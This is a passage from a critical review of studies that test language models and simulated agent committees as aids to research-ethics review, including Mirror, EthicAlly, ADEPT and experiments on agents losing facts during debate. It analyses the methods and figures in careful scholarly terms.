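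The robot study comes closest to a direct test of discussion length. According to its methods section, one team of agents had five rounds of discussion and the other had 15, but the results section gives 15 rounds for both. Apart from the themes they shared, the first team listed six problems and the second listed 19, including job losses, environmental damage and overdependence on technology. Each team held only one discussion. Still, if the methods section is right, the extra rounds helped the agents identify familiar harms but not corporate misconduct.

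Longer lists didn't solve the problem for Gemini either. The four agents wrote 25 requirements for the review detector and 28 for the sign-language app, but still missed seven of the 21 requirements from the interviews. List length seems to explain missing categories better than missing details.

### What people missed and what models padded

Some of the models' additions are valuable. In the robot study, only the agents warned about dependence on technology, which is a reasonable concern about robots that run a household. Neither the agents nor the human experts directly mentioned deepfakes, which Rousi and colleagues later considered an important omission.

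In the study of two applications, the two methods produced 25 requirements that appeared in neither the interviews nor the other method's output, and Yamani and colleagues judged 21 of them relevant. For the review detector, the single prompt produced requirements for an appeals process documented in both Arabic and English and an interface that works with screen readers. For the sign-language app, the agents produced requirements for ways to opt out and an incident response plan. An interview of about half an hour with one developer is a weak baseline, but many real projects get less ethical review than that.

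Developers often list no risks in their model cards, the pages they publish to describe their models. *RiskRAG* (2025) found risk-related sections in only 14% of the model cards it examined. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), which compares developers' and researchers' lists of risks with recorded incidents, also notes that most model cards mention none. A generic list from a language model would be better than no list, though it might give developers an excuse not to look for other risks.

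Allaham and Diakopoulos tried GPT-4 on their own paper. The output included two concerns they had already covered, biased training data and overreliance on models. It also included the concern that people might trust public policy less if they thought AI had influenced it, which the researchers had not considered and called a crucial point.

Other additions contributed little. Both teams of agents in the robot study listed "ethical considerations" as an ethical concern, which only restates the question. They also raised facial recognition and freedom of assembly, which have little to do with robots cooperating in a home. In the study of two applications, three of the four additions judged irrelevant or less relevant concerned fairness in sentiment analysis, although the requirements already covered fairness for the whole system. The fourth was a requirement to comply with a security standard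 that might not apply.

Some of the agents' requirements were also suspiciously precise, such as a 72-hour deadline for answering appeals and 99.9% availability for the review detector. Yamani and colleagues praise such figures because they make requirements testable. But the paper gives no reason for choosing 72 hours over 24, and a developer might mistake an invented number for an established rule. It is more honest to leave a placeholder for people to fill in, as the agents sometimes did.

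The ratings in the news experiment show that vague concerns can easily pass a quality check. Raters found 99% of the harms GPT-4 described very plausible but thought 79% needed more explanation. They rated 75% as very relevant to what the technology could do, compared with 88% for the Mistral model trained on news. But between 9% and 15% of what the trained models wrote did not describe a harm.

The raters also judged none of the harms in the models' outputs implausible. For Neuralink's brain implants, GPT-4's output included the risk that hackers could gain access to private thoughts, while the trained Mistral's included mind control. The raters called mind control "somewhat plausible". Because their standard was so lenient, a high plausibility score is little help in deciding whether an ethics reviewer should spend time on a concern.

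## Does giving a model the relevant rules improve its reviews?

Giving a model the relevant rules probably helps it find violations. In the most detailed test so far, on 100 research applications, GPT-4.1's F1 score rose from 0.18 to 0.65 when it worked inside a system that looked up the rules and checked them one at a time. But the system also chose which passages the model read, so the rules may account for only part of the improvement.

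Simpler tools name laws and guidelines in the prompt or turn them into a list of questions. The evidence that this improves reviews is weaker, because evaluations of these tools don't compare reviews written with and without the rules.

### How Mirror checks an application

*Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai. The system's rule checker handles expedited review, the quicker procedure for studies with minimal risk, and a simulated committee handles cases that rules can't settle.

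Before any applications arrive, Mirror turns regulations and guidelines into a database of rules. The software splits each document into clauses and each clause into single requirements. Different documents often state the same requirement in different words, so Mirror groups requirements with similar meanings and merges each group into one rule.

Every rule has four parts: a condition, a subject, a duty and an action. For example, a rule might be that if a study recruits children (condition), the investigator (subject) must (duty) obtain a parent's consent (action). The software makes most of its mistakes in the conditions. If it dropped the condition from this rule, every study would need consent from the participants' parents. Experts therefore review the conditions before Mirror uses them. The rules are also divided by type of research, so a requirement for biomedical experiments isn't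 applied to a social survey.

Mirror first identifies the type of research in an application and who has duties under the rules, such as the investigators or their institution. It then selects every rule for that type of research and those parties, whereas most search systems would keep only the rules that best match the text. Ding and colleagues chose this approach because they consider it worse to miss a rule that applies than to check one that doesn't.

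For each rule, Mirror then finds the 20 passages in the application that are closest to it in meaning, and another model picks the five most informative. A language model uses the rule and these five passages to decide whether the application complies, and explains its verdict with references to the text. Finally, Mirror combines the verdicts into a report with a summary of the main risks.

Checking every rule is practical only if false alarms are rare. Suppose 50 rules apply to an application and it breaks one of them. A model that wrongly reports a violation for 4% of the other 49 rules will add about two false alarms.

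The design has two other likely weak points. First, if Mirror misidentifies the type of research, it will check the application against the wrong set of rules, and Ding and colleagues don't report how often this happens. Second, many violations are omissions, such as a consent form that doesn't mention the right to withdraw. Five passages can't establish that something is missing, because it could appear elsewhere in the application.

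### The test on 100 applications

A language model called EthicsLLM normally gives the verdicts. Ding and colleagues made it by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, on about 41,000 questions with answers and explanations. Another model wrote the questions from 22,424 documents on ethics. About 86% of the questions came from books and papers, and only 10% from regulations and guidelines.

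The test used 100 real applications with identifying details removed. Experts had marked the rules each application broke, the passages that showed the violations, and their reasons. Three general models reviewed the applications first with instructions only, and then inside Mirror's pipeline, where they received the same rules, passages and prompts as EthicsLLM. Experts also scored the reports from 0 to 1 for professionalism, which covered clarity, completeness, references to regulations and tone.

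| Model | Setting | Recall | Precision | F1 | Professionalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | instructions only | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | instructions only | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | instructions only | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | pipeline | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | pipeline | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | pipeline | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
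| EthicsLLM | pipeline | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

All three general models did much better with the pipeline. Training on ethics texts then raised Qwen3-8B's F1 from 0.58 to 0.84, well above GPT-4.1's score in the same pipeline.

Ding and colleagues report rates but not counts. The rates for every model except the untrained Qwen3-8B are consistent with a total of 144 violations. If that total is right, EthicsLLM found 136 violations and raised 42 false alarms, while GPT-4.1 in the pipeline found 91 and raised 43. A committee could easily check 42 false alarms in 100 applications. If nobody read the applications that EthicsLLM cleared, up to eight violations would go unnoticed.

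The untrained Qwen3-8B's rates don't fit a total of 144 violations, or any simple variation on it. Ding and colleagues may have calculated the rates differently or left out some applications. The mismatch matters because these rates are the only direct measure of what the training added.

### What made the difference?

The models' scores look suspiciously low when they were given only instructions. If there were 144 violations, GPT-4.1 flagged only about 100, or one per application, and 22 of these were correct. In the experiment by Hey and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude listed six to nine issues for a single proposal. GPT-4.1 may have had instructions to report only clear violations, or the experts may have ignored comments that didn't match a particular rule. Either would make the pipeline's advantage look larger than it is.

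The comparison also changes several things at once. With instructions only, a model reviews the whole application at once. In the pipeline, it answers a single yes-or-no question for each rule, using the rule and five relevant passages. Narrow questions could help even if the model already knows all the rules. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan saw some improvement from this approach when they gave models several prompts about the same medical case.

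Two more tests would help separate these effects. In one, the model would review the whole application with the relevant rules pasted into its prompt. In the other, it would answer the same narrow questions without the search for passages. Ding and colleagues ran neither, and they didn't test EthicsLLM on the applications without the pipeline. Training alone might therefore have produced much of the gain, although this is hard to guess because general models scored low without the pipeline.

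Better knowledge of regulations doesn't fully explain the benefit of training either. On a separate set of questions about regulations, EthicsLLM answered 66% correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 62%. That four-point lead seems too small to explain the gap between 136 and 91 violations. Perhaps the training made EthicsLLM better at applying a rule to a passage, or perhaps its training texts included many of the regulations behind Mirror's rules.

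A larger model might not need the special training. When models could reason step by step, DeepSeek-R1 answered 82% of the regulatory questions correctly, compared with 63% for EthicsLLM. But the test on applications didn't include DeepSeek-R1 or allow step-by-step reasoning. All the general models in that test have since been superseded, so its results support the pipeline more than they support choosing a small specialised model today.

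Oddly, GPT-4.1's professionalism score slipped from 0.41 to 0.40 in the pipeline, even though it found about four times as many violations. DeepSeek-V3's score stayed at 0.20. If the experts were judging completeness and references to regulations, both scores should have risen. They may have given more weight to tone and presentation, which would favour a model trained on professional ethics texts. Ding and colleagues don't mention hiding the models' identities from the experts.

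The same research group built the rules, the system and the test. Ding and colleagues don't report how often a second expert would have marked the same violations, so there is no human baseline. They acknowledge that most of the applications were fairly standard life-science studies, with too few high-risk trials, multi-site studies or sensitive social research. The test had no separate category for AI systems. So EthicsLLM's recall of 0.94 doesn't show how well the system would review, say, a hiring algorithm, where the rules are newer and experts may disagree more about what they require.

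### Checking information sheets

A much simpler approach is to turn the rules into questions and ask a model each one. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot this way on six clinical-trial applications, using 32 questions about the participant information sheet. Two blinded reviewers rated 77.6% of Claude's answers "very good", compared with 56.7% for ChatGPT and 45.2% for Copilot. Claude's answers also contained the least invented information, and it took about seven minutes per application, while Copilot took 23.

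The questions are mostly about whether certain text is present and how it is worded. Some require the model to find undefined abbreviations, a contact for complaints or a section on the right to withdraw. Eight quote standard wording about the use of personal data, so the model can check the sheet against the exact requirement. Another is about whether the sheet contains the sponsor's approved wording on data protection, but it doesn't supply that wording, so the model can identify text that looks suitable but can't check whether the sponsor approved it.

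None of the 32 questions tests whether the information is true or complete. For risks, the model is asked to find the section and copy it out, so a sheet that mentioned headaches but left out a risk of stroke would pass. The work is still useful because checking standard paragraphs is tedious and a missing contact number can delay a study. But the reviewers were judging how well the models handled documents, and all three models are now old.

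### Where the checklist failed

Two bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, on the NeurIPS paper checklist. The checklist has 16 questions on topics such as limitations, research on people, safeguards and effects on society. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers*, Wielinga (2026) gave the model about 80 papers from NeurIPS 2024 and the full guidelines for every question. The model answered each question with yes, no or not applicable. Five annotators answered the same questions for about 20 papers each.

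Simeonova (2026), in *Large Language Models for Reviewing Research Papers*, used the same set of papers and reported an average accuracy of 0.85 but an average kappa of only 0.58. This gap is typical of checklists where many questions have the same answer for nearly every paper.

Wielinga found that accuracy was above roughly 94% on questions such as whether the paper described its experiments. It was about 65% on whether the paper discussed its broader impacts, and 47% on whether it credited existing datasets and software and stated their licences.

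The model did poorly on licences and on the documentation of new datasets and software, even though the annotators agreed very well on the first (average kappa 0.90) and perfectly on the second. In the abstract, Wielinga largely concludes that the model struggled where people disagreed, but acknowledges these exceptions later in the thesis.

The idea fits the question about broader impacts better, though there is little evidence. The kappas for the four pairs of annotators were 1, 1, −1 and 0, averaging 0.25. Each pair was meant to share only five papers, so one or two answers could change the result completely. The five annotators included both students, and neither thesis indicates that any of them had training in ethics review.

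Missing information explains some of the errors. Gemini received only the main PDF, while the annotators could also check supplementary files and code repositories. The model would miss a licence named only in a repository, however well it understood the rule. Wielinga also found that Gemini often answered "no" to the question about broader impacts because the paper had no section with that title, although the authors discussed the subject elsewhere.

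Giving the model the exact guidelines could also have reduced its agreement with people. The guidelines ask papers to name the licence for every dataset, model and piece of code they use. A model that applies this strictly will answer "no" if one licence is missing, while a person may be satisfied if the paper cites everything properly. Wielinga doesn't test this explanation, and there was no run without the guidelines, so we can't tell whether they helped.

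Unlike NeurIPS's own checklist assistant, Gemini didn't see the authors' justifications for their answers, so authors couldn't use them to get a favourable answer from the model. But even a correct answer doesn't settle the main ethical question, because a paper that mentions a trivial harm and ignores a serious one still discusses negative impacts.

### Naming the standards in the prompt

*EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) gives its model even less of the rules. The tool is a prototype for researchers in the social sciences and humanities who want advice before they apply to an ethics committee. Grohmann chairs the ethics committee of the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research institution, and does not propose that the tool replace the committee.

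On the EthicAlly website, a researcher enters a field, a country and a proposal. The site sends these to Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, with a long prompt that names the Nuremberg Code, the Belmont Report and the Declaration of Helsinki. The prompt separates principles that always apply, such as informed consent, from those that depend on the study, such as cultural sensitivity. After 30 to 60 seconds, the researcher gets a report with problems, suggested changes and a risk score from 1 to 5.

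EthicAlly doesn't retrieve the text of these standards, so the model relies on what it learned about them in training. This may be enough for famous documents, but it is riskier for local law, because the country field indicates which law to consider without providing its text.

Claude also wrote the first version of the prompt. Grohmann suspected that a model could best identify the information it needed, but the evaluation doesn't compare Claude's prompt with one written by a person.

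For the evaluation, ChatGPT-4o wrote 25 fictional proposals, each with an ethical problem that Grohmann specified. Some were based on real applications. Grohmann told ChatGPT to hide serious breaches, such as scientific racism or conversion therapy for gay people, as if someone were trying to deceive a committee. EthicAlly found the intended problem in every proposal but one, a plan to offer homeless people incentives to work. Grohmann saw the plan as an attempt to make homeless people conform to social norms, but EthicAlly's report treated it as harmless. Grohmann concedes that many human reviewers would have done the same.

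The high recall, 24 out of 25, covers only the problems Grohmann planted. The evaluation doesn't count false alarms or compare the reports with human reviews. The AI-written proposals may also be easier to review than real ones. In one published example, an orthopaedic consultant plans to interview patients on the ward he runs. The proposal says outright that he is both the lead researcher and the lead consultant, so a reviewer doesn't need to infer the conflict of interest.

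The example report gives this study the highest risk score and says that it cannot be approved and that safeguards alone cannot fix it. But the report's first recommendations, removing the consultant from recruitment and interviewing and bringing in an independent researcher, would solve most of the problem. The report also lists several lesser concerns and recommends leaving at least 24 to 48 hours between recruitment and consent. It gives no source for that figure, and a student could easily mistake the suggestion for a legal requirement.

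Research ethics professionals whom Grohmann knew also tried the website, and all said they had a good impression of it. This is weak evidence, because they tested it informally and knew the developer. One of them had taken a position that fellow committee members criticised as too strict, and EthicAlly's output supported it. Using the model for a second opinion is reasonable, but its output doesn't show who was right.

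### Past decisions and the EU AI Act

Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed giving a model one committee's past decisions as well as its rules. Nobody seems to have published a test of this. Ding and colleagues point out that the proposal included no dataset or demonstration. Their own training and test material contains little from real committee archives, partly because the archives are confidential.

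Past decisions could help a model interpret vague requirements, such as how much payment a committee considers excessive, but they could also pass on the committee's mistakes. Grohmann warns that a committee biased against qualitative research would produce a model with the same bias. The disagreement among English committees about opt-out consent suggests a similar problem. A model that retrieved decisions from one of the three committees that rejected opt-out consent would probably recommend rejection, while a model that used another committee's records might recommend approval. Each could predict its own committee's decisions well without helping anyone decide whether the practice is acceptable.

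Retrieval is easier to apply to a narrower question. Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, use it to check whether trial consent forms allow participants' data to be reused. The answer depends largely on the form's wording, so much of the work is finding the right passage.

For AI systems, the closest equivalent to Mirror's test is *AIReg-Bench* (2025). Legal experts read excerpts from an AI system's technical documentation, rated how likely the system was to comply with a particular article of the EU AI Act, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and explained their ratings. Researchers can then compare a model's ratings and reasons with the experts'. A five-point scale suits unclear cases better than Mirror's yes-or-no verdicts. However, *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) notes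 that the excerpts are synthetic. Real documentation may be longer, messier and less candid.

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* tests whether models can answer questions about the Act, with a list of criteria for each correct answer. Good answers to such questions would be only weak evidence that a model can review a system. In the tests of Mirror, GPT-4.1 answered 62% of questions about regulations correctly, but when given only instructions, it found 15% of the violations in the applications. Even if the 15% figure is too low, knowing a rule is easier than noticing that a long document breaks it.

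### Compliance and ethical judgement

Critics of rule-based review argue that a project can follow every rule and still be unethical. Grohmann describes a long dispute over this in the social sciences, where many researchers think mandatory review has turned ethics into a "tick box exercise". Anthropologists, for example, object to committees that judge open-ended fieldwork by the standards of a clinical trial.

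The objection is at least as strong for AI systems, because the rules for American boards leave out the people whom a finished system might later harm, so checking the rules more accurately wouldn't help those people.

Defenders can reply that much of ethics review is checking compliance. In the English exercise on herbal medicine, more than a third of the themes concerned the information sheet or the consent form. A tool that found these problems in advance would leave the committee more time for other problems. Rules can also draw attention to people whom a reviewer might forget. A rule requiring consent from everyone whose data a project collects would have pointed Gemini to the people in the sign-language app's training videos.

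This reply is convincing for rules about paperwork, but many rules, such as the American requirements to minimise risks and select participants fairly, require ethical judgement. A model can have the exact text of these requirements and still misjudge whether a particular risk is necessary. Mirror's results don't separate such rules from simple ones, so we don't know whether EthicsLLM's 136 correct findings were mainly missing documents or included difficult judgements about risk. We would learn more from separate scores for each kind of rule than from a higher overall F1.

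Rules also need exceptions. One of Grohmann's fictional proposals involved undocumented migrants hiding from the police at the EU border. Signed consent forms could have exposed and endangered them, so the researchers planned to get verbal consent through interpreters. EthicAlly's report accepted this and suggested checking several times that participants still agreed. A checker that looked only for signed forms would have reported a violation.

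Applicants may also learn to write for the tool. Grohmann cites a concern that researchers could avoid words that trigger a flag, and reports that EthicAlly coped fairly well with disguised proposals in the small test. A fixed list of rules is probably easier to satisfy on paper. If every applicant adds a paragraph about vulnerable participants because a tool told them to, the committee can no longer use that paragraph to tell which researchers had thought about the problem themselves.

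## Do several deliberating agents come closer to human reviewers than one model?

Several agents can cover more ethical issues than one, but there is little evidence that this is because they discuss the issues with each other. Published results for Mirror's simulated committee, the most developed of these systems for reviewing research, cover only two proposals. In a much larger experiment on public controversies and everyday moral conflicts, agents dropped many of the important facts as they moved towards agreement.

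### What discussion could add

The agents are usually copies of one model with different roles. Roles could help because a copy told to answer as a lawyer may mention a platform's terms of service, while one told to answer as a patient may mention extra hospital visits. Agents can also challenge each other, for example over whether a proposal specifies who will delete the recordings.

However, copies of a model have the same training, so they may all miss the same harm even when given different roles. They may also adopt each other's answers too easily. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which debate improved models' answers to reasoning and factual questions. It also cites studies in which debate's advantage over a single model shrank once the single model had a better prompt, and others in which agents agreed too early.

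Some of the benefit of using several agents doesn't depend on discussion. Suppose an agent notices a certain problem in 30% of its reviews. If six agents review the proposal separately and their omissions are independent, their combined list will include the problem 88% of the time. If the group instead keeps only the issues that at least four agents raise, the chance falls to 7%, well below the 30% for a single agent.

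Agents tend to miss the same issues, so combining their lists adds less than it would if their omissions were independent. In the experiment by Hey and colleagues, five GPT-4o reports together contained only about two more of the ethicists' issues than an average single report. A combined list also includes every agent's bad ideas. Discussion could help, because an agent that has to defend a weak concern may drop it.

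### Mirror's simulated committee

Ding and colleagues designed the committee for proposals that Mirror's rule checker can't settle. Its membership follows Chinese regulations from 2023. Six agents play an ethics reviewer, a life scientist, a doctor, a lawyer, a specialist in the proposal's field and a representative of the public. Under the regulations, committees should also consider gender diversity, so the software assigns each agent a gender at random. It is hard to see what this adds to a language model's review.

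Each expert agent begins by reviewing the proposal alone. It looks at ten dimensions:

- minimising risk
- scientific validity
- informed consent
- data protection
- justice
- vulnerability
- conflicts of interest
- compensation
- accountability
- coordination across jurisdictions

The agents' concerns go onto a list. The relevant expert agent debates each concern with an agent that plays the principal investigator, the researcher in charge of the study. The investigator agent responds with an explanation, a justification or a safeguard, and the expert agent decides whether the answer is good enough. If they haven't settled the concern after a fixed number of rounds, it stays open. Finally, a secretary agent without a vote writes the committee's assessment, noting which expert raised each concern and any remaining disagreement.

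The experts therefore debate the investigator, not each other, so the lawyer never tells the doctor what the doctor missed. The debate can settle a concern or keep it open, but it has no step for adding new concerns. It should mainly affect precision, while recall depends on the separate reviews that come before it.

The debate could reduce recall. The investigator agent is also a language model, so it could invent a safeguard that the real researchers never planned. If the expert agent accepted that answer, the committee would drop a valid concern. According to one part of the paper, the final report includes both resolved and open concerns, but another part mentions only the open ones. Including both would be much safer, because a human reader could check why the agents dropped a concern.

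### Two proposals out of ten

Senior ethics experts wrote ten fictional proposals to test the committee. Each contained a problem that rules alone would not settle, such as conflicting obligations or an unclear level of risk. Experts then compared the output of Mirror and two general models side by side and commented freely. Ding and colleagues don't specify whether these were the same experts who wrote the proposals.

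One proposal described a study of a hereditary disease in which researchers would draw up family trees and offer optional genetic tests. The reviews from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 both covered consent, privacy and the security of genetic data. Only Mirror's review covered misattributed parentage, the possibility that a test shows a child is not biologically related to a supposed parent. When an agent playing a genetic-medicine expert asked about this, the investigator agent gave no clear plan for telling the family or offering psychological support, so Mirror left the concern open.

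Raising the risk of misattributed parentage was useful, because the proposal never mentioned it and the consequences for a family could be serious. But the problem is well known in family genetics, so a single model told to review the proposal as a geneticist might have raised it too, and the debate probably added little. If the investigator agent had only the proposal to work from, its failure to describe a plan showed only that the proposal didn't contain one.

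In the other published case, researchers wanted to test a traditional herbal formula on people with a chronic condition. China classifies the formula's ingredients as both food and medicine. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 found no major ethical concerns. Mirror's traditional-medicine expert asked whether anyone had assessed the toxicity of each ingredient for these patients. The investigator agent could not answer, so the question stayed open.

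The question is reasonable, but a reviewer could ask for more safety data about almost any trial. Ding and colleagues don't report how often the committee made unnecessary requests. They also give no scores for any of the ten proposals and no results for the other eight.

It is also unclear what Mirror was compared with. The paper's methods section lists GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, each acting as a single reviewer, but its results section lists GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 "under identical committee configurations".

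Under either description, we can't attribute Mirror's better questions to deliberation. If the other models worked alone, Mirror differed from them in its roles, its debate, the amount of text it generated and its specially trained model, EthicsLLM. Any of these could have produced the better questions. If the other models also had committees, the difference probably came from EthicsLLM, which had a large effect in the test of Mirror's rule checker.

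### Changing the members of a panel

In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) tested whether a simulated panel's conclusions depend on its membership. The system, ADEPT, used six copies of OpenAI's o3 (2025). Each had a persona with its own principles, typical questions and forbidden lines of argument. The personas made opening statements, replied to each other and voted in a secret ballot.

They had to choose a rule for allocating 32 ventilators among 58 patients in an English health system. Under the "reallocate" rule, doctors could take a ventilator from a patient whose condition worsened and give it to someone else. The "tie-break" rule ranked patients by prognosis and used a weighted lottery only if patients tied for the last ventilator. The "keep" rule let patients keep their ventilators until they died or treatment became futile. A fourth rule, which favoured essential workers, received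 no votes.

Zohny ran one debate, then replaced two of the six personas and ran another.

| Persona | Vote in the first debate | Vote in the second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | tie-break | tie-break |
| Intensive-care nurse | reallocate | tie-break |
| Consequentialist | reallocate | tie-break |
| Virtue ethicist | tie-break | keep |
| Catholic bioethicist | tie-break | not on the panel |
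| Care ethicist | tie-break | not on the panel |
| Legal adviser | not on the panel | tie-break |
| Deontologist | not on the panel | keep |

The tie-break rule won both debates by four votes to two, but only the disability-rights advocate voted for it both times. Three of the four personas that took part in both debates changed their votes, although the paper's abstract says all four changed their final positions.

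Zohny attributes the changes to the new members. This is plausible. The legal adviser argued that no English authority supports taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, and in the same debate the consequentialist began to give more weight to lawsuits and public trust. But Zohny ran each panel only once, and the model's settings allowed its answers to vary, so some votes might have changed even in a rerun of the first debate with the same personas.

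The arguments were sometimes weaker than they appeared. In the first debate, the consequentialist estimated that reallocating ventilators would save six to nine more people than a fixed allocation. In the second, it estimated that the tie-break rule would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2%, or about one person at most among 58 patients. The care ethicist also supported its claims with two citations that Zohny found inaccurate.

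Most supporters of the tie-break rule also said that it protected patients from losing their ventilators to someone else, though its text doesn't mention withdrawal. The personas may have guessed correctly, because two of the other rules explicitly allowed withdrawal, but a careful human committee would probably have asked whether this one did. Personas with very different ethical theories can share an assumption that comes from the underlying model.

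Zohny acknowledges that the model's own leanings could explain why the same rule won twice. No human panel discussed the scenario, so the experiment doesn't measure agreement with human judgement. Zohny presents ADEPT mainly as a way to explore arguments, and it is useful for that if people check the claims. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow’s Impossibility*, also study debate about scarce hospital care. Two agents negotiate over three rounds, and one retrieves texts from a particular ethical framework. The study examines whether fairness can emerge from the exchange, not whether the agents agree with human reviewers.

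### More text

*Can We Trust AI Agents?* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Agbese and colleagues, 2024) describes LLM-MAS, an early system now mainly of historical interest. Two programmer agents and an AI ethicist agent worked on three projects based on real incidents, including a recruitment tool inspired by Amazon's system that ranked women lower. The agents talked for five rounds and produced about 2,000 lines of text and code per project, while a single prompt to ChatGPT produced about 80 lines and no code.

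The researchers treat the longer output as a sign of quality, but the agents had 15 turns and ChatGPT had one. The agents averaged roughly 130 lines per turn. They also ran on GPT-4o mini, while the single prompt ran on the larger GPT-4o, so the number of agents wasn't the only difference.

GPT-4o then sorted the output into themes, and nobody checked the sorting. The agents' themes included avoiding bias and complying with the EU AI Act, but both were already requirements in the recruitment project's description. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues didn't compare the output with an expert's list of ethical issues, so we can't use the extra 1,900 lines to judge agreement with human reviewers.

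A newer prototype, EeVA, also aims to support ethical deliberation. The aggregator PulseAugur lists a paper by Milford, Malgir and Vazquez on a proof-of-concept test of its workflow. They argue that people often misunderstand ethical deliberation as a search for a single right answer, which is a fair reason not to judge such a tool by its agreement with one panel. But a proof of concept mostly shows that a workflow can run, so human ethicists would still need to judge whether the tool improves their deliberations.

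### Losing facts while reaching agreement

Wan and colleagues studied the discussion itself. They used 1,044 news articles about public issues and 710 everyday conflicts from Scruples, in which Reddit users ask whether they were in the wrong. Human annotators had disagreed on each of the Reddit cases. Every case came with a yes-or-no question.

GPT-5 broke the background of each case into short factual statements. It marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone understood or judged the case. It then divided the facts into four overlapping sets, none of which contained every fact. Each agent received one set and was assigned an answer of yes or no.

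Each agent first wrote a post that had to mention all its facts. In each of three further rounds, it read its own previous statement and those of other agents, then wrote a paragraph with its updated view. The agents had instructions to keep the facts they knew as far as possible. Wan and colleagues tried groups in which every agent read every other agent's statements, and groups arranged in a chain or a tree.

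Wan and colleagues measured how many facts the group kept with the Jaccard index, which compares the facts it started with to those in its latest statements. If a group starts with ten facts and six still appear somewhere, the score is 0.6. The table gives the percentage of critical facts that at least one agent still stated after the third round. Results for the tree were close to those for the chain.

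| Model | Reddit, all connected | Reddit, chain | News, all connected | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.2 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 64.8 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 70.9 |

The groups therefore lost between 22% and 73% of the critical facts. GPT-4.1, the oldest of the three models, lost far more than the others, so newer models may well lose fewer.

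Wan and colleagues also report drops of 61% to 85% for individual agents, but these figures overstate the loss. An agent that starts with five facts and learns five more from the others gets a Jaccard score of only 0.5, despite losing none. GPT-5's labels for which facts were critical are also somewhat uncertain. Human annotators agreed with them about 77% of the time, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.54.

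Most of the loss of critical facts seems to come from interaction between agents. When GPT-4.1 rewrote its view of the news cases three times without hearing from other agents, it lost 19.2% of them, compared with 67.8% in the full discussion. Agents may have dropped facts because they were adapting to each other, or because they had more material to fit into one paragraph.

This second explanation matters for ethics review. Wan and colleagues' agents passed on only their latest statements, so a fact was lost once every agent had left it out. Mirror keeps a list of concerns and the earlier arguments about them, which should prevent some of this loss. Wan and colleagues recommend similar measures, such as a shared record of evidence.

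They also measured how far the agents' answers converged, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\log p(\theta)$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the share of agents giving answer $\theta$, which is yes or no. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 when four agents split two against two, 0.56 when they split three against one, and 0 when they all agree. With GPT-4.1 agents, entropy fell steadily over the rounds and was well below that of real discussions on social media.

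Some of this convergence is harmless, because Wan and colleagues assigned the agents' starting answers and an agent may have dropped an answer it had no good reason to keep. But in ethics review, agreement among agents can hide a dispute among human reviewers. If six agents all accepted opt-out consent, a reader would not learn that English committees had split over it.

In 59% to 76% of cases, the agents' final majority answer matched the one the same model gave when asked directly. Wan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's existing leanings shape the consensus. That may be true, but random answers to yes-or-no questions would match about half the time, and the two answers may sometimes match because the evidence supports them.

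The facts that survived were slightly more general than those that disappeared, averaging 2.73 versus 2.33 on a five-point scale of abstraction. The difference is small, but it is a bad sign for ethics review, where models already tend to miss details of a particular system. GPT-5 also judged whether the facts that remained anywhere in the group would give a misleading picture of the case. The share judged misleading rose from 31.0% after the first round to 64.5% after the third for Reddit cases, and from 33.9% to 58.4% for news cases.

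### Did debate make the answers worse?

Wan and colleagues also tested groups on less controversial Reddit cases, choosing only those that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The groups got 19.2% of these cases wrong, but because of how the cases were chosen, this does not show that debate does worse than a single model.

If the single model is right about 80 of 100 cases and a group gets 19.2% of those 80 wrong, the group loses about 15 correct answers. It would break even if it corrected 15 of the 20 cases that the single model got wrong, but the experiment didn't include such cases, so it didn't test this. The agents in the main experiment also started with partial information, while agents reviewing a research proposal would normally all read the whole document. The answers counted as correct came from Reddit users, not ethicists.

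Giving agents stubborn personas preserved more disagreement but not many more facts. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of critical facts in the news cases, compared with 35.7% for groups that combined three versions of GPT. Wan and colleagues conclude that mixing models slows the loss. But groups of only Gemini 3 or only Qwen 3.5 kept more than the mixed groups, so replacing the weakest model would have helped more than adding variety.

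Discussion also spread false information. Wan and colleagues gave one agent in a GPT-4.1 group a false claim about a news story and told it to argue the opposite side. The false claim appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, although GPT-4.1 had identified every such claim when it had the full story. Wan and colleagues report that the false claim also reduced the share of critical facts kept from 46.5% to 19.3%. But the 46.5% matches their result for Reddit cases, and their result for news is 32.2%, so the real reduction was probably smaller.

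A safeguard invented by a simulated investigator could spread through a committee in the same way, even though the investigator isn't trying to deceive anyone. This would be especially hard to notice if the final report contained only points the agents agreed on.

### One agent, separate reviews or debate

The study by Yamani and colleagues comes closer to a fair test because the single prompt and the four agents ran on the same model. The agents wrote and revised more text but recovered no more of the developers' requirements. However, the study covered only two applications and did not test several agents working separately.

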